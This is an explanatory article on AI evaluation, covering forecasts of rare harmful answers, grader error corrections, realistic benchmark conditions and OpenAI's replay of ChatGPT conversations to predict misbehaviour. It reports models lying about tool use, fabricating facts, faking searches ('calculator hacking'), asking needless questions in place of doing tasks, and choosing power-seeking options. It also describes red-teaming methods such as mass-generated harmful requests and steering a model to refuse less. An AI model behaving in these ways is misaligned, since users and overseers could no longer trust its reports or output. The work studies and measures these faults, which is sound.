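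Suppose that the riskiest 1% of requests in a test each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The highest probability would then be about 10^−6 among 100 requests and 10^−4 among 1,000, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If this pattern continues with each tenfold increase in requests, the highest probability would be about 10^−2.67 among 10,000 requests and 10^−1.78, or one in 60, among 100,000. A test with 1,000 requests and one answer to each would very likely have shown no harmful answers. Small probabilities also add up across many requests. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

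To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From tests with 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when going from 900 requests to 90,000. Some misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts based on a line.

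In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to seek more power. Their forecasts of the model's highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in cases where no prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely choice, which are the cases where a developer would need a forecast.

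None of this is precise enough to rank two similar models by their rarest failures. In the closest comparison, forecasts were used to predict which of two models would write the more effective harmful requests for a given budget. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. Accuracy rose to 79% where the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold. The longest forecasts also covered only about three orders of magnitude, from 100 requests to 90,000, while going from a test of 1,000 requests to a billion a day would mean covering six.

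Measuring the probability for each request takes a lot of computation, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a method that needs less in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it used its most likely wording. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

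Their method, importance sampling, changes the internal activity of a copy of the model so that it refuses less often. They collect the copy's answers and weight each harmful one by how much less likely it is under the original model. If 200 of 500 answers are harmful, and each is 4,000 times more likely to come from the altered copy than from the original, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 200 / (500 × 4,000), or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the network, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude.

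The more efficient estimates made it practical to test rewordings. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to elicit harmful answers. For the open model Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from below one in a million to 19% with the worst paraphrase. If a test uses only one wording per request, its estimate of how often users will get a harmful answer to that request can therefore be off by several orders of magnitude.

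Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk from new requests. If F(τ) is the share of test requests whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a probability of harm above τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. They estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases, and the forecasts fitted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because the split was random and most questions probably had paraphrases in both parts. They also used the observed shares without fitting a line to the tail, so the formula gives zero probability to any request riskier than the riskiest one used to estimate F.

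Both methods assume that future requests resemble past ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that users try new things as models improve. Both changes are likely at launch, so a forecast from last month's traffic is least reliable when the developer needs it. Repeating the forecast on traffic from the first days after launch would help.

### When the grader makes mistakes

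In large samples, the grader that labels answers as failures is usually a language model. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of acceptable answers. Among 100,000 answers, the grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and 1,998 of the 99,900 acceptable answers. Only about 4% of the 2,088 flagged answers are real failures. If a new model halves the failure rate, the number of flags falls to about 2,044, a 2% drop that is no larger than the chance variation from one sample to the next.

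The correction for this is older than language models. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let π be the true failure rate, s the grader's sensitivity (the share of failures it flags) and c its specificity (the share of acceptable answers it passes). The share of answers it flags is

f = s × π + (1 − c) × (1 − π)

Solving for π, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in the same way for the rate of positive labels, gives

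π = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example this is (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88, which equals the true failure rate of 0.1%. But the tester has to know the specificity, c, almost exactly. If it is 98.0% and the tester believes it is 98.1%, the corrected failure rate is 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the tester believes it is 97.9%, the corrected rate is negative.

People have to measure s and c by grading some of the same answers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 judged whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It matched the reference labels on 61 of 70 similar pairs (s = 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (c = 0.968). With three mistakes in 94, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The paper rightly includes this uncertainty in its final intervals for 65,704 pairs,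 but this still required assuming that the error rates were the same across all of them.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive how large the uncertainty is. With failures as the outcome of interest, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable and failed answers that people have graded. When failures are rare, π² is tiny and the middle term dominates. With 1,000 human-graded acceptable answers, the standard error in the example is at least 0.5 points, five times the failure rate itself. If people simply graded 1,000 random answers and ignored the machine, the standard error would be 0.1 points.

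Lee and colleagues work out when corrected machine grades are better than the human grades alone. If 0.1% of answers fail and the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be about 99.9%. Roughly, the false-alarm rate has to be lower than the failure rate. Even when half of all answers fail, the easiest case, both must exceed 85%. None of the seven graders they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

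For rare failures, the machine grader works better as a filter. People could read the 2,088 flagged answers and find the 90 real failures among them, with about a fiftieth of the work of reading everything. The 10 failures that the grader missed are among the other 97,912 answers. If people read 3,000 of those and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1%, or about 98 missed failures.

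Comparing models adds the risk that the grader's error rates differ between them. Suppose the new model halves the failure rate but writes in a style that raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 2% to 2.2%. The grader now flags about 2,244 answers, more than before. Applying the correction measured on the old model gives the new model a failure rate of 0.28%, nearly triple the old model's rate, even though its true rate is half.

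Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the failure rate changes, as long as the grader's error rates do not. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether those error rates stay the same when the model changes. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the small open model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than another, Qwen 2.5. Raw grades from the grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction shared by both models put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the shared correction magnified the resulting error. On mathematics questions, where the grader's error rates for the two models were not clearly different, the shared correction still showed a deficit of 8.9 points, although the models were practically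 equal. Anyone using this correction to compare an old and a new model therefore needs human grades for both.

### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general way to combine human and machine grades, with no assumptions about how the machine makes its mistakes. The machine grades a large sample, and people grade a small random sample that the machine also grades. The estimate is the machine's average on the large sample plus the average difference between human and machine grades on the small one.

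Suppose the machine marks 12.0% of 100,000 answers as failures. The machine and people then both grade another 1,000 answers, and the machine fails 12.4% while people fail 9.0%. The machine's failure rate is therefore 3.4 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 12.0 − 3.4 = 8.6%. The precision of this estimate depends on how often the machine and people disagree. If 4.4% of the 1,000 answers fail only with the machine and 1.0% fail only with people, the standard error is 0.73 points. With the 1,000 human grades alone, it would be 0.91 points.

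The plain version can do worse than the human grades alone when the machine is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the machine grades by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human grades, and at λ = 1 it is the plain version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine is biased. In the example the best weight is about 0.63, which gives an estimate of 8.7% and a standard error of 0.62 points. Without the machine, people would have to grade about 2,100 answers to get the same standard error.

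Machine grades save little human grading when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 0.1% and the earlier grader, which flags 2% of acceptable answers, the plain version has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points from 1,000 human grades, compared with 0.10 for the human grades alone. Giving the machine grades the best weight, about 0.04, reduces the variance to only 4% below that of the human grades alone. Machine grades can greatly reduce the human grading needed to measure a common fault, such as answers that ignore half of the question, but they add little to an estimate of a one-in-a-thousand fault unless the grader's false alarms are even rarer than the fault.

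The human-graded answers must also come from the same model and the same mix of requests as the rest. In Fiedler's biology test, the weighted version used separate human grades for each model and correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true value was 4.8, which fell outside its interval. More human grades narrowed the interval without removing the error.

All these corrections treat the human grade as the truth. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question in biology, but much less so for judging whether a conversation gave someone what they wanted, which Hicke and Tomlinson often disagreed about. In such cases, a developer has to decide what counts as a failure before any of these formulas can give a meaningful rate.

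## Controlled tests that make benchmark conditions more like real use

A controlled test keeps the task fixed and changes one condition, such as the wording of the request, the product used to send it or the scoring method. The tester can then attribute any change in the score to that condition.

Scores usually fall as test conditions become more realistic. A launch claim is about the difference between two models, so a fall in their scores does not refute it. Suppose an old model scores 60 on a benchmark and a new one scores 70. If realistic wording lowers both scores by 8 points, to 52 and 62, users still get the full gain of 10. If it lowers the old model's score by 8 points and the new model's by 12, the gain shrinks to 6. Most studies of this kind emphasise the fall for each model and leave readers to work out how the gain changed.

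### Wording and missing information

Programming suits studies of wording because a computer can check whether the result works. The SWE-bench benchmarks use bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects on GitHub. A model gets the report or request, along with the code as it stood at the time, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The patch passes if it satisfies hidden tests that came with the project's own fix. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these problems, and SWE-bench Pro has harder ones from larger projects.

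In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared these reports with what programmers actually type. They took the first request from each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents. Removing small talk, text from other programs and pasted model output left 718 requests. In 88% of them, the programmer stated the problem and little or nothing else, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks. The tone was casual in 87% of the real requests and formal in 94% of the benchmark tasks. The real requests could still be long, and averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in four coding benchmarks.

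Benchmarks that use real requests, such as CursorBench from the coding company Cursor, differ from other benchmarks in both the tasks and their wording. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues rewrote existing benchmark tasks. GPT-5.4 sorted the sentences of each task into categories, such as the problem itself, the behaviour the user wants, the steps to reproduce the fault and details of the user's computer. The researchers could then drop any category and have the model rewrite the rest casually, while keeping code and error messages intact. They did this for 381 tasks that contained every necessary category and passed their quality checks.

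All seven models solved fewer tasks from the bare requests. Their success rates fell by 6.4 points on average, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest, fell from 53.9% to 45.9%. Success rates fell by 9.1 points for fixing faults and by 3.7 points for adding features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, although only half a point separated the two on the bare requests. For a buyer, the two models are about equally good at such requests, but MiMo costs less than half as much per task.

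With four of the models, Kim and colleagues then removed one category at a time. Casual style alone had no detectable effect. Dropping steps to reproduce a fault, computer details and miscellaneous information lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Dropping the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, and the loss was clear for all four models. For new features, the user's reason for wanting them accounted for 3.4 points on average, though the effect was clear for only one model. Only 5% of real requests included this information, the most useful kind.

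Some of the 8 points may come from the scoring. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on an empty file but doesn't say whether the program should print a warning or do nothing. The hidden tests accept only one of these repairs, but the user might be happy with either. A real user can also answer a question or correct the agent in the next message, whereas the experiment allowed only one request. For both reasons, the 6.4-point fall probably overstates what programmers lose. The experiment also used models weaker than the leading ones of the time, and the leading models may be better at guessing what a user left out.

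In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) found much larger swings in scores on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and had a language model reword each one about 20 times on average. Another model discarded rewordings that changed the correct answer. Phi-4, a small open model, got 93.4% of the grade-school mathematics problems right in their original wording. It got 99.2% right in at least one wording, but only 38.2% right in every wording. Across the eight models and three benchmarks, the gap between the at-least-one-wording and every-wording scores averaged 74.7 points.

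The worst score sounds more alarming than it is, because missing any one of some 20 rewordings counts as failure. A model with an independent 95.5% chance of answering each of 21 versions correctly would get all of them right only 38% of the time. The results for individual kinds of rewording are more informative. Adding blank space made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. Rewording also corrected some wrong answers. Nobody checked by hand that the rewordings kept the same answer, and when Thakur and colleagues used other models to write and grade them, the average share of problems lost fell from 45.9% to about 35%. All eight models were small, with at most 34 billion parameters, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in ChatGPT or Claude.

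### The same question in the chat product

Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to APIs and chat products between March and May 2026 to measure the effect of the system around a model. They tested seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks covering topics including science, mathematics, social bias and factual knowledge.

Wang and colleagues set up new accounts, using the same plan for all accounts at each provider, and turned off memory and chat history. They asked every question five times, each time in a new chat. They also turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini's search can't be turned off, so they told it not to search. They sent each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other, which reduced the risk that an update would affect only one of them. The same software graded both sets of answers.

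All seven models scored lower in the chat product than through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points and by 3.4 on average. They were also less consistent in the chat product, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

The largest gap between the API and the chat products was on a test of flattery, the fault that had led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The test uses pairs of stories about a personal conflict, with the writer in the right in one and in the wrong in the other. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times. The average score was 79.1% through the API and 67.2% in the chat products, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 72.6% to 44.2%. The average gap across the other eight benchmarks was about 2.4 points.

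The API and chat rankings agreed closely when the systems' scores were far apart. On a test of factual knowledge with scores from about 12% to 63%, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96. On MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, it was 0.11. A buyer can therefore put some trust in a large lead on an API benchmark, but a lead of a point or two may well disappear in the product.

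Wang and colleagues describe ChatGPT's gap as comparable to the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4, which they put at 4.5 points. They averaged the size of the difference on each benchmark regardless of which version did better, so the figure doesn't show how much the newer version improved. They also tested GPT 5.4 with reasoning switched off. In that setting it scored 1.3 points lower than GPT 5.3 on average, despite being 14.4 points better on the flattery test.

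The cause of the gap is unclear. When Wang and colleagues added the providers' published system prompts to API requests, the answers became about as inconsistent as in the chat product, but the accuracy gap hardly changed. Changing how randomly the model chooses its words had no clear effect on accuracy either. The exact model version behind the chat window is unknown, so part of the gap may come from a different model rather than the product around it. This matters little to users, who get the chat product's answers either way. A bigger limitation is that the prompts were exam questions, some preceded by 25 worked examples, which hardly anyone types into a chat window.

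Many users also leave personalisation on. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) tested the effect of this in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy the answers into a survey. They also sent the prompts through the API to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. Ho and Koyejo also worked on the later study, but the two Wangs are different people.

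Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, and users got much more varied answers than the API gave. When the prompt asked for companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but only 35% of the users' answers. The other four prompts were benchmark questions, two on medicine and two on ethics, and Wang, Ho and Koyejo chose ones that already produced different answers through the API. On one medicine question, all four possible answers appeared among the users' results. This is good evidence that two people can ask the same thing and get different answers, but four hand-picked questions can't show how personalisation affects accuracy in general.

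To bring a benchmark closer to real use, Wang, Ho and Koyejo simulated ten users by adding old WildChat conversations or a personal profile before each of 514 MMLU questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower for these simulated users than in any run without the additions. The researchers argue that the variation is large enough to reorder a public ranking in which 3.7 points separated first place from fifth. That would happen only if personalisation affected competing models differently. If it lowers every model's score by about the same amount, users still gain as much from switching models.

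### Getting it right every time

Someone who relies on a model for routine work may care whether it succeeds every time, which an average score does not show. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 simple prompts. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Each of the 136 families of prompts has an original and three variants that change details such as the names, clause order or picture.

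Each model answered every prompt six times, and Kelly and colleagues calculated two main scores from the results. The first is the chance that a single answer is right. The second, stricter score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it answers each of the four prompts in a family four times. The five best of the 18 models in the main comparison scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 86% on the stricter score.

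The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single answers and 92.4% on the strict score. If its errors had been independent and spread evenly across prompts, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16). It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts that it nearly always got wrong. Asking again therefore hardly helped, and the chance of at least one right answer rose only from 97.8% with one try to 97.9% with four.

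Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliably models handle easy requests in general. Individual testers working without tools also made mistakes. They answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on single answers. No one measured how often a person would get all 16 right.

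The single-answer score is more useful for someone who asks one question and reads the reply, and the strict score for a company that runs the same job thousands of times without checking the results.

### Scoring a patch as a maintainer would

A project's maintainers review each patch before merging it into the shared code. They may reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it is hard to read or breaks something the tests do not cover. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a patch.) METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

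Maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. The models' acceptance rates were 34.9 percentage points below their automated test scores before the adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

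Maintainers rejected some patches over style or the project's conventions, but rejected others because they did not fix the problem or because they broke other code. The models had one attempt and could not respond to a review, as a human programmer normally would, so METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable patches. But METR also told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made acceptance easier. The maintainers' score is the better guide for a user who wants to merge a patch without further work. If the user expects to send it back with comments, the right figure probably lies between the maintainers' score and the benchmark score.

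Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, turned this kind of review into a benchmark for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, while other patches earn points for quality.

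Several checks go beyond ordinary testing. One runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. Another checks that the patch doesn't change unrelated files, and a language model judges whether its style follows the maintainer's instructions. In one task, the model has to send all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the patch fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

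In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on FrontierCode, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. These scores can't be compared with SWE-bench scores to measure the effect of stricter grading, because the tasks also differ. FrontierCode is more useful for checking whether a new model writes better patches than the last one by the maintainers' standards. Cognition, which sells coding tools, keeps the tasks private, so developers can't easily train on them.

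### When a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench Verified was once a standard measure of progress in coding. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description never mentioned.

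That makes about 82 faulty problems out of 500. If no fair solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. A benchmark in this state is saturated, meaning better models can no longer score much higher.

Models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems and solutions in training, which is called contamination. OpenAI found evidence of this in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced one project's fix exactly. It also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a setting that the tests required but the description left out, and linked the setting to a later version of the software.

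Saturation hides real gains. Contamination can also distort comparisons, because a new model that has seen more of the answers than the old one will score higher even if it is no better at programming. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found less contamination, but later found similar faults in that benchmark's tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers wrote such tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions.

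These flaws also affect controlled tests that reuse SWE-bench problems. A model that remembers the fix for a bug can repair it without a full description. The drop that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore be smaller than the drop on a company's private code, which the model has never seen.

### Does the gain shrink too?

Wang and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Kelly and colleagues published enough data to compare gains between models as well as each model's scores. The table below shows how many points the second model in each pair was ahead of the first before and after the change in conditions.

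| Models | Change in conditions | Gain before | Gain after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant to GPT 5.4 Thinking | API to chat product | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | API to chat product | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.6 | API to chat product | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro | Full to bare coding requests | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 to V2.5 Pro | Full to bare coding requests | 0.7 | 3.3 |
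| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | One right answer to 16 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 | One right answer to 16 | 7.7 | 24.0 |

Every model's score fell in the more realistic or stricter condition, but the gain shrank in only one of the seven pairs. Much of that decrease comes from WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a sentence refers to. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% on it through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. Without WinoGrande, the gain is about 3.5 points through the API and 2.4 in ChatGPT. MiMo's larger lead on bare requests could be chance, since repeated runs of the same model typically differed by a point or more.

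This is encouraging for launch claims, but the evidence is limited because only the last two pairs are successive versions of the same model. The DeepSeek, MiMo and Claude pairs compare smaller models with larger ones, and the first pair combines a new version with a switch to longer reasoning.

The large gains in the last two rows are partly arithmetic, because a small improvement in each answer adds up over 16 answers. The newer Astra model is also more consistent than the older one. Both had about a 98% chance of getting a prompt right at least once in four tries, but the chance of getting it right all four times rose from 94.9% to 97.5%. Many users would notice this change, though it mostly doesn't show up in the single-answer score.

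METR found what it calls weak evidence that gains are smaller when maintainers do the scoring. Across the five models, the maintainers' adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5 points). The difference falls to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) if the comparison includes only models that led the benchmark when they were released. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' rate rose faster than the automated score.

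METR found that Claude Opus 4 passed the automated tests on 60 of the 95 problems, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches. Most of the improvement was in patches that now passed the tests but still had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed the tests on only three more problems than Opus 4, and improved mainly in code quality. Programmers who relied on the test scores would therefore have overestimated the first upgrade and underestimated the second.

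Each of these tests keeps its tasks fixed, so none shows what happens when the mix of requests changes. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) describes a case where the mix made a large difference, although it compares search methods rather than models. The system it studies answers questions from the Danish National Encyclopedia and declines to answer if it finds no relevant article. One method searches by keywords and by similarity of meaning. A slower one has a language model write an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it, which raises the total time per question from 37 to 96 seconds.

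The costlier method found sources for a larger share of queries than the cheaper one in both tests. Its lead was 32.9 percentage points on 1,000 keyword queries written by language models, but 14.2 points (86.4% against 72.2%) on 1,000 queries from real users. Real users often typed little more than the name of a topic, such as "human anatomy", which a keyword search could match directly to an article. The cheaper method already found sources for most of the real users' queries, so the costlier one had less to add.

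## Replaying real conversations through a new model

A developer can use records of what people asked an old model to estimate what they will ask a new one. In a replay, software removes the old model's last answer from each recorded conversation and has the new model write another. The requests keep their real wording and conversation history, and a random sample of them roughly matches the service's mix of requests.

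In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested replay at OpenAI in a study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They call the method deployment simulation and use it to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. Their results therefore concern faults rather than helpfulness, though some of the faults, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task, would annoy any user. OpenAI notes in its summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that the same method could measure any property of a model's answers.

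### From old conversations to a forecast

The simulation starts with a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Software deletes everything after the sampled message in each conversation, and the candidate model then writes the next answer in a setting that imitates ChatGPT.

Next, an automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers add any it finds to their list, write grading instructions for each kind on the list, and then stop changing them. A language model grades the answers, and the share it flags is the forecast. If the company releases the new model, the researchers run the same grader on its real answers and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

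Replaying conversations from before a release gives a forecast of the new model's failure rate. The forecast averages the model's failure rates on different kinds of requests, weighted by how common each kind was before the release. The rate after release is the same average, but weighted by how common each kind is after the release. The two are equal if the mix of requests stays the same and the model behaves in the replay as it does in the product.

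Using the same grader for both rates hides some of its mistakes. A grader that misses half of all lies will miss them both before and after release, so the forecast can look accurate even though the true rate of lying is twice the forecast.

About 700,000 of the conversations came from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their "Thinking" versions. The conversations date from August 2025 to March 2026 and came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, the API, Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results are little evidence of how a model handles a spreadsheet or a contract.

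They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful or forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing search results or asking needless questions instead of doing the task.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when the model was already in use. No one on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome. However, OpenAI did not have those forecasts when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

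### How good the forecasts were

For a launch decision, the direction of a change may matter more than its exact size. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across nine categories of forbidden content and three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

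Three of the 13 cases concerned extremism, where none of the models had failed on any difficult prompt. The difficult prompts therefore showed no change, which counted as a wrong answer each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation's correct forecasts on extremism are also weak evidence, because they rest on very few flagged answers. It forecast rates of 0.7 per 100,000 answers for GPT-5 and 1.3 for GPT-5.1, which would mean one and two flagged answers in samples of about 200,000.

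When the real change was smaller than 1.5×, the simulation got the direction right in only 8 of 14 cases, compared with 9 for the difficult prompts. A developer can't know in advance which rates will change a lot, but it can use the size of the forecast change as a guide. Based on the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5× in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10 of them. That is good enough to justify a closer look at a category before launch when the simulation forecasts a large change.

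The forecasts of the rates themselves had a median error of 1.5×. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a 1.5× error means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Across 60 forecasts for the three releases, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehavior only about as well as assuming that they would match the previous model's. Both methods had a median error of about 1.5×, and the correlation with the real rates was about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption. Most of this correlation exists because some faults are always common and others always rare, which a developer already knows from the previous model.

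Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would forecast better than assuming no change, but the data did not support it. Their main score measures how surprising the observed counts would be if a forecast were true. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis gave p = 0.20, but it contained a copying error that favoured the simulation.

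The table shows some of the rates, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Confirmation hacking (needless questions) | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
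| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast of no change would have missed. It also forecast that calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, would almost disappear. Instead the rate tripled, to 21 times the forecast. On the researchers' score, the large loss on fabricated facts and large win on lying about tools nearly cancel out, and calculator hacking accounts for almost 90% of the remaining deficit.

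The simulation predicted rates more accurately than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5×, but in only 3 of the other 9. This difference is partly built into the comparison, since assuming no change must do badly where the change was large.

A second registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat rates estimated from the difficult prompts. It did in 6 of 9 categories, with p = 0.047 for the average score. Williams and colleagues don't treat this as confirmation, because they had corrected a mistake in the difficult-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. Those estimates were also a weak baseline, since each category's estimate came from a line fitted to only three earlier models.

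### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users' requests have changed since the old conversations. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This replay has the same model and requests as real use, so any difference from the real rate must come from the environment or from chance. Comparing it with the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations gives the effect of the older requests.

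Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real answers. When the researchers replay its own conversations, they get 10 per 100,000, so the environment makes the estimate too low by a factor of 2. When they replay GPT-5.2's conversations instead, they get 12, so using older requests raises the estimate by a factor of 1.2. The final forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of about 1.7. Because the two errors partly cancel, fixing only one could make the forecast worse.

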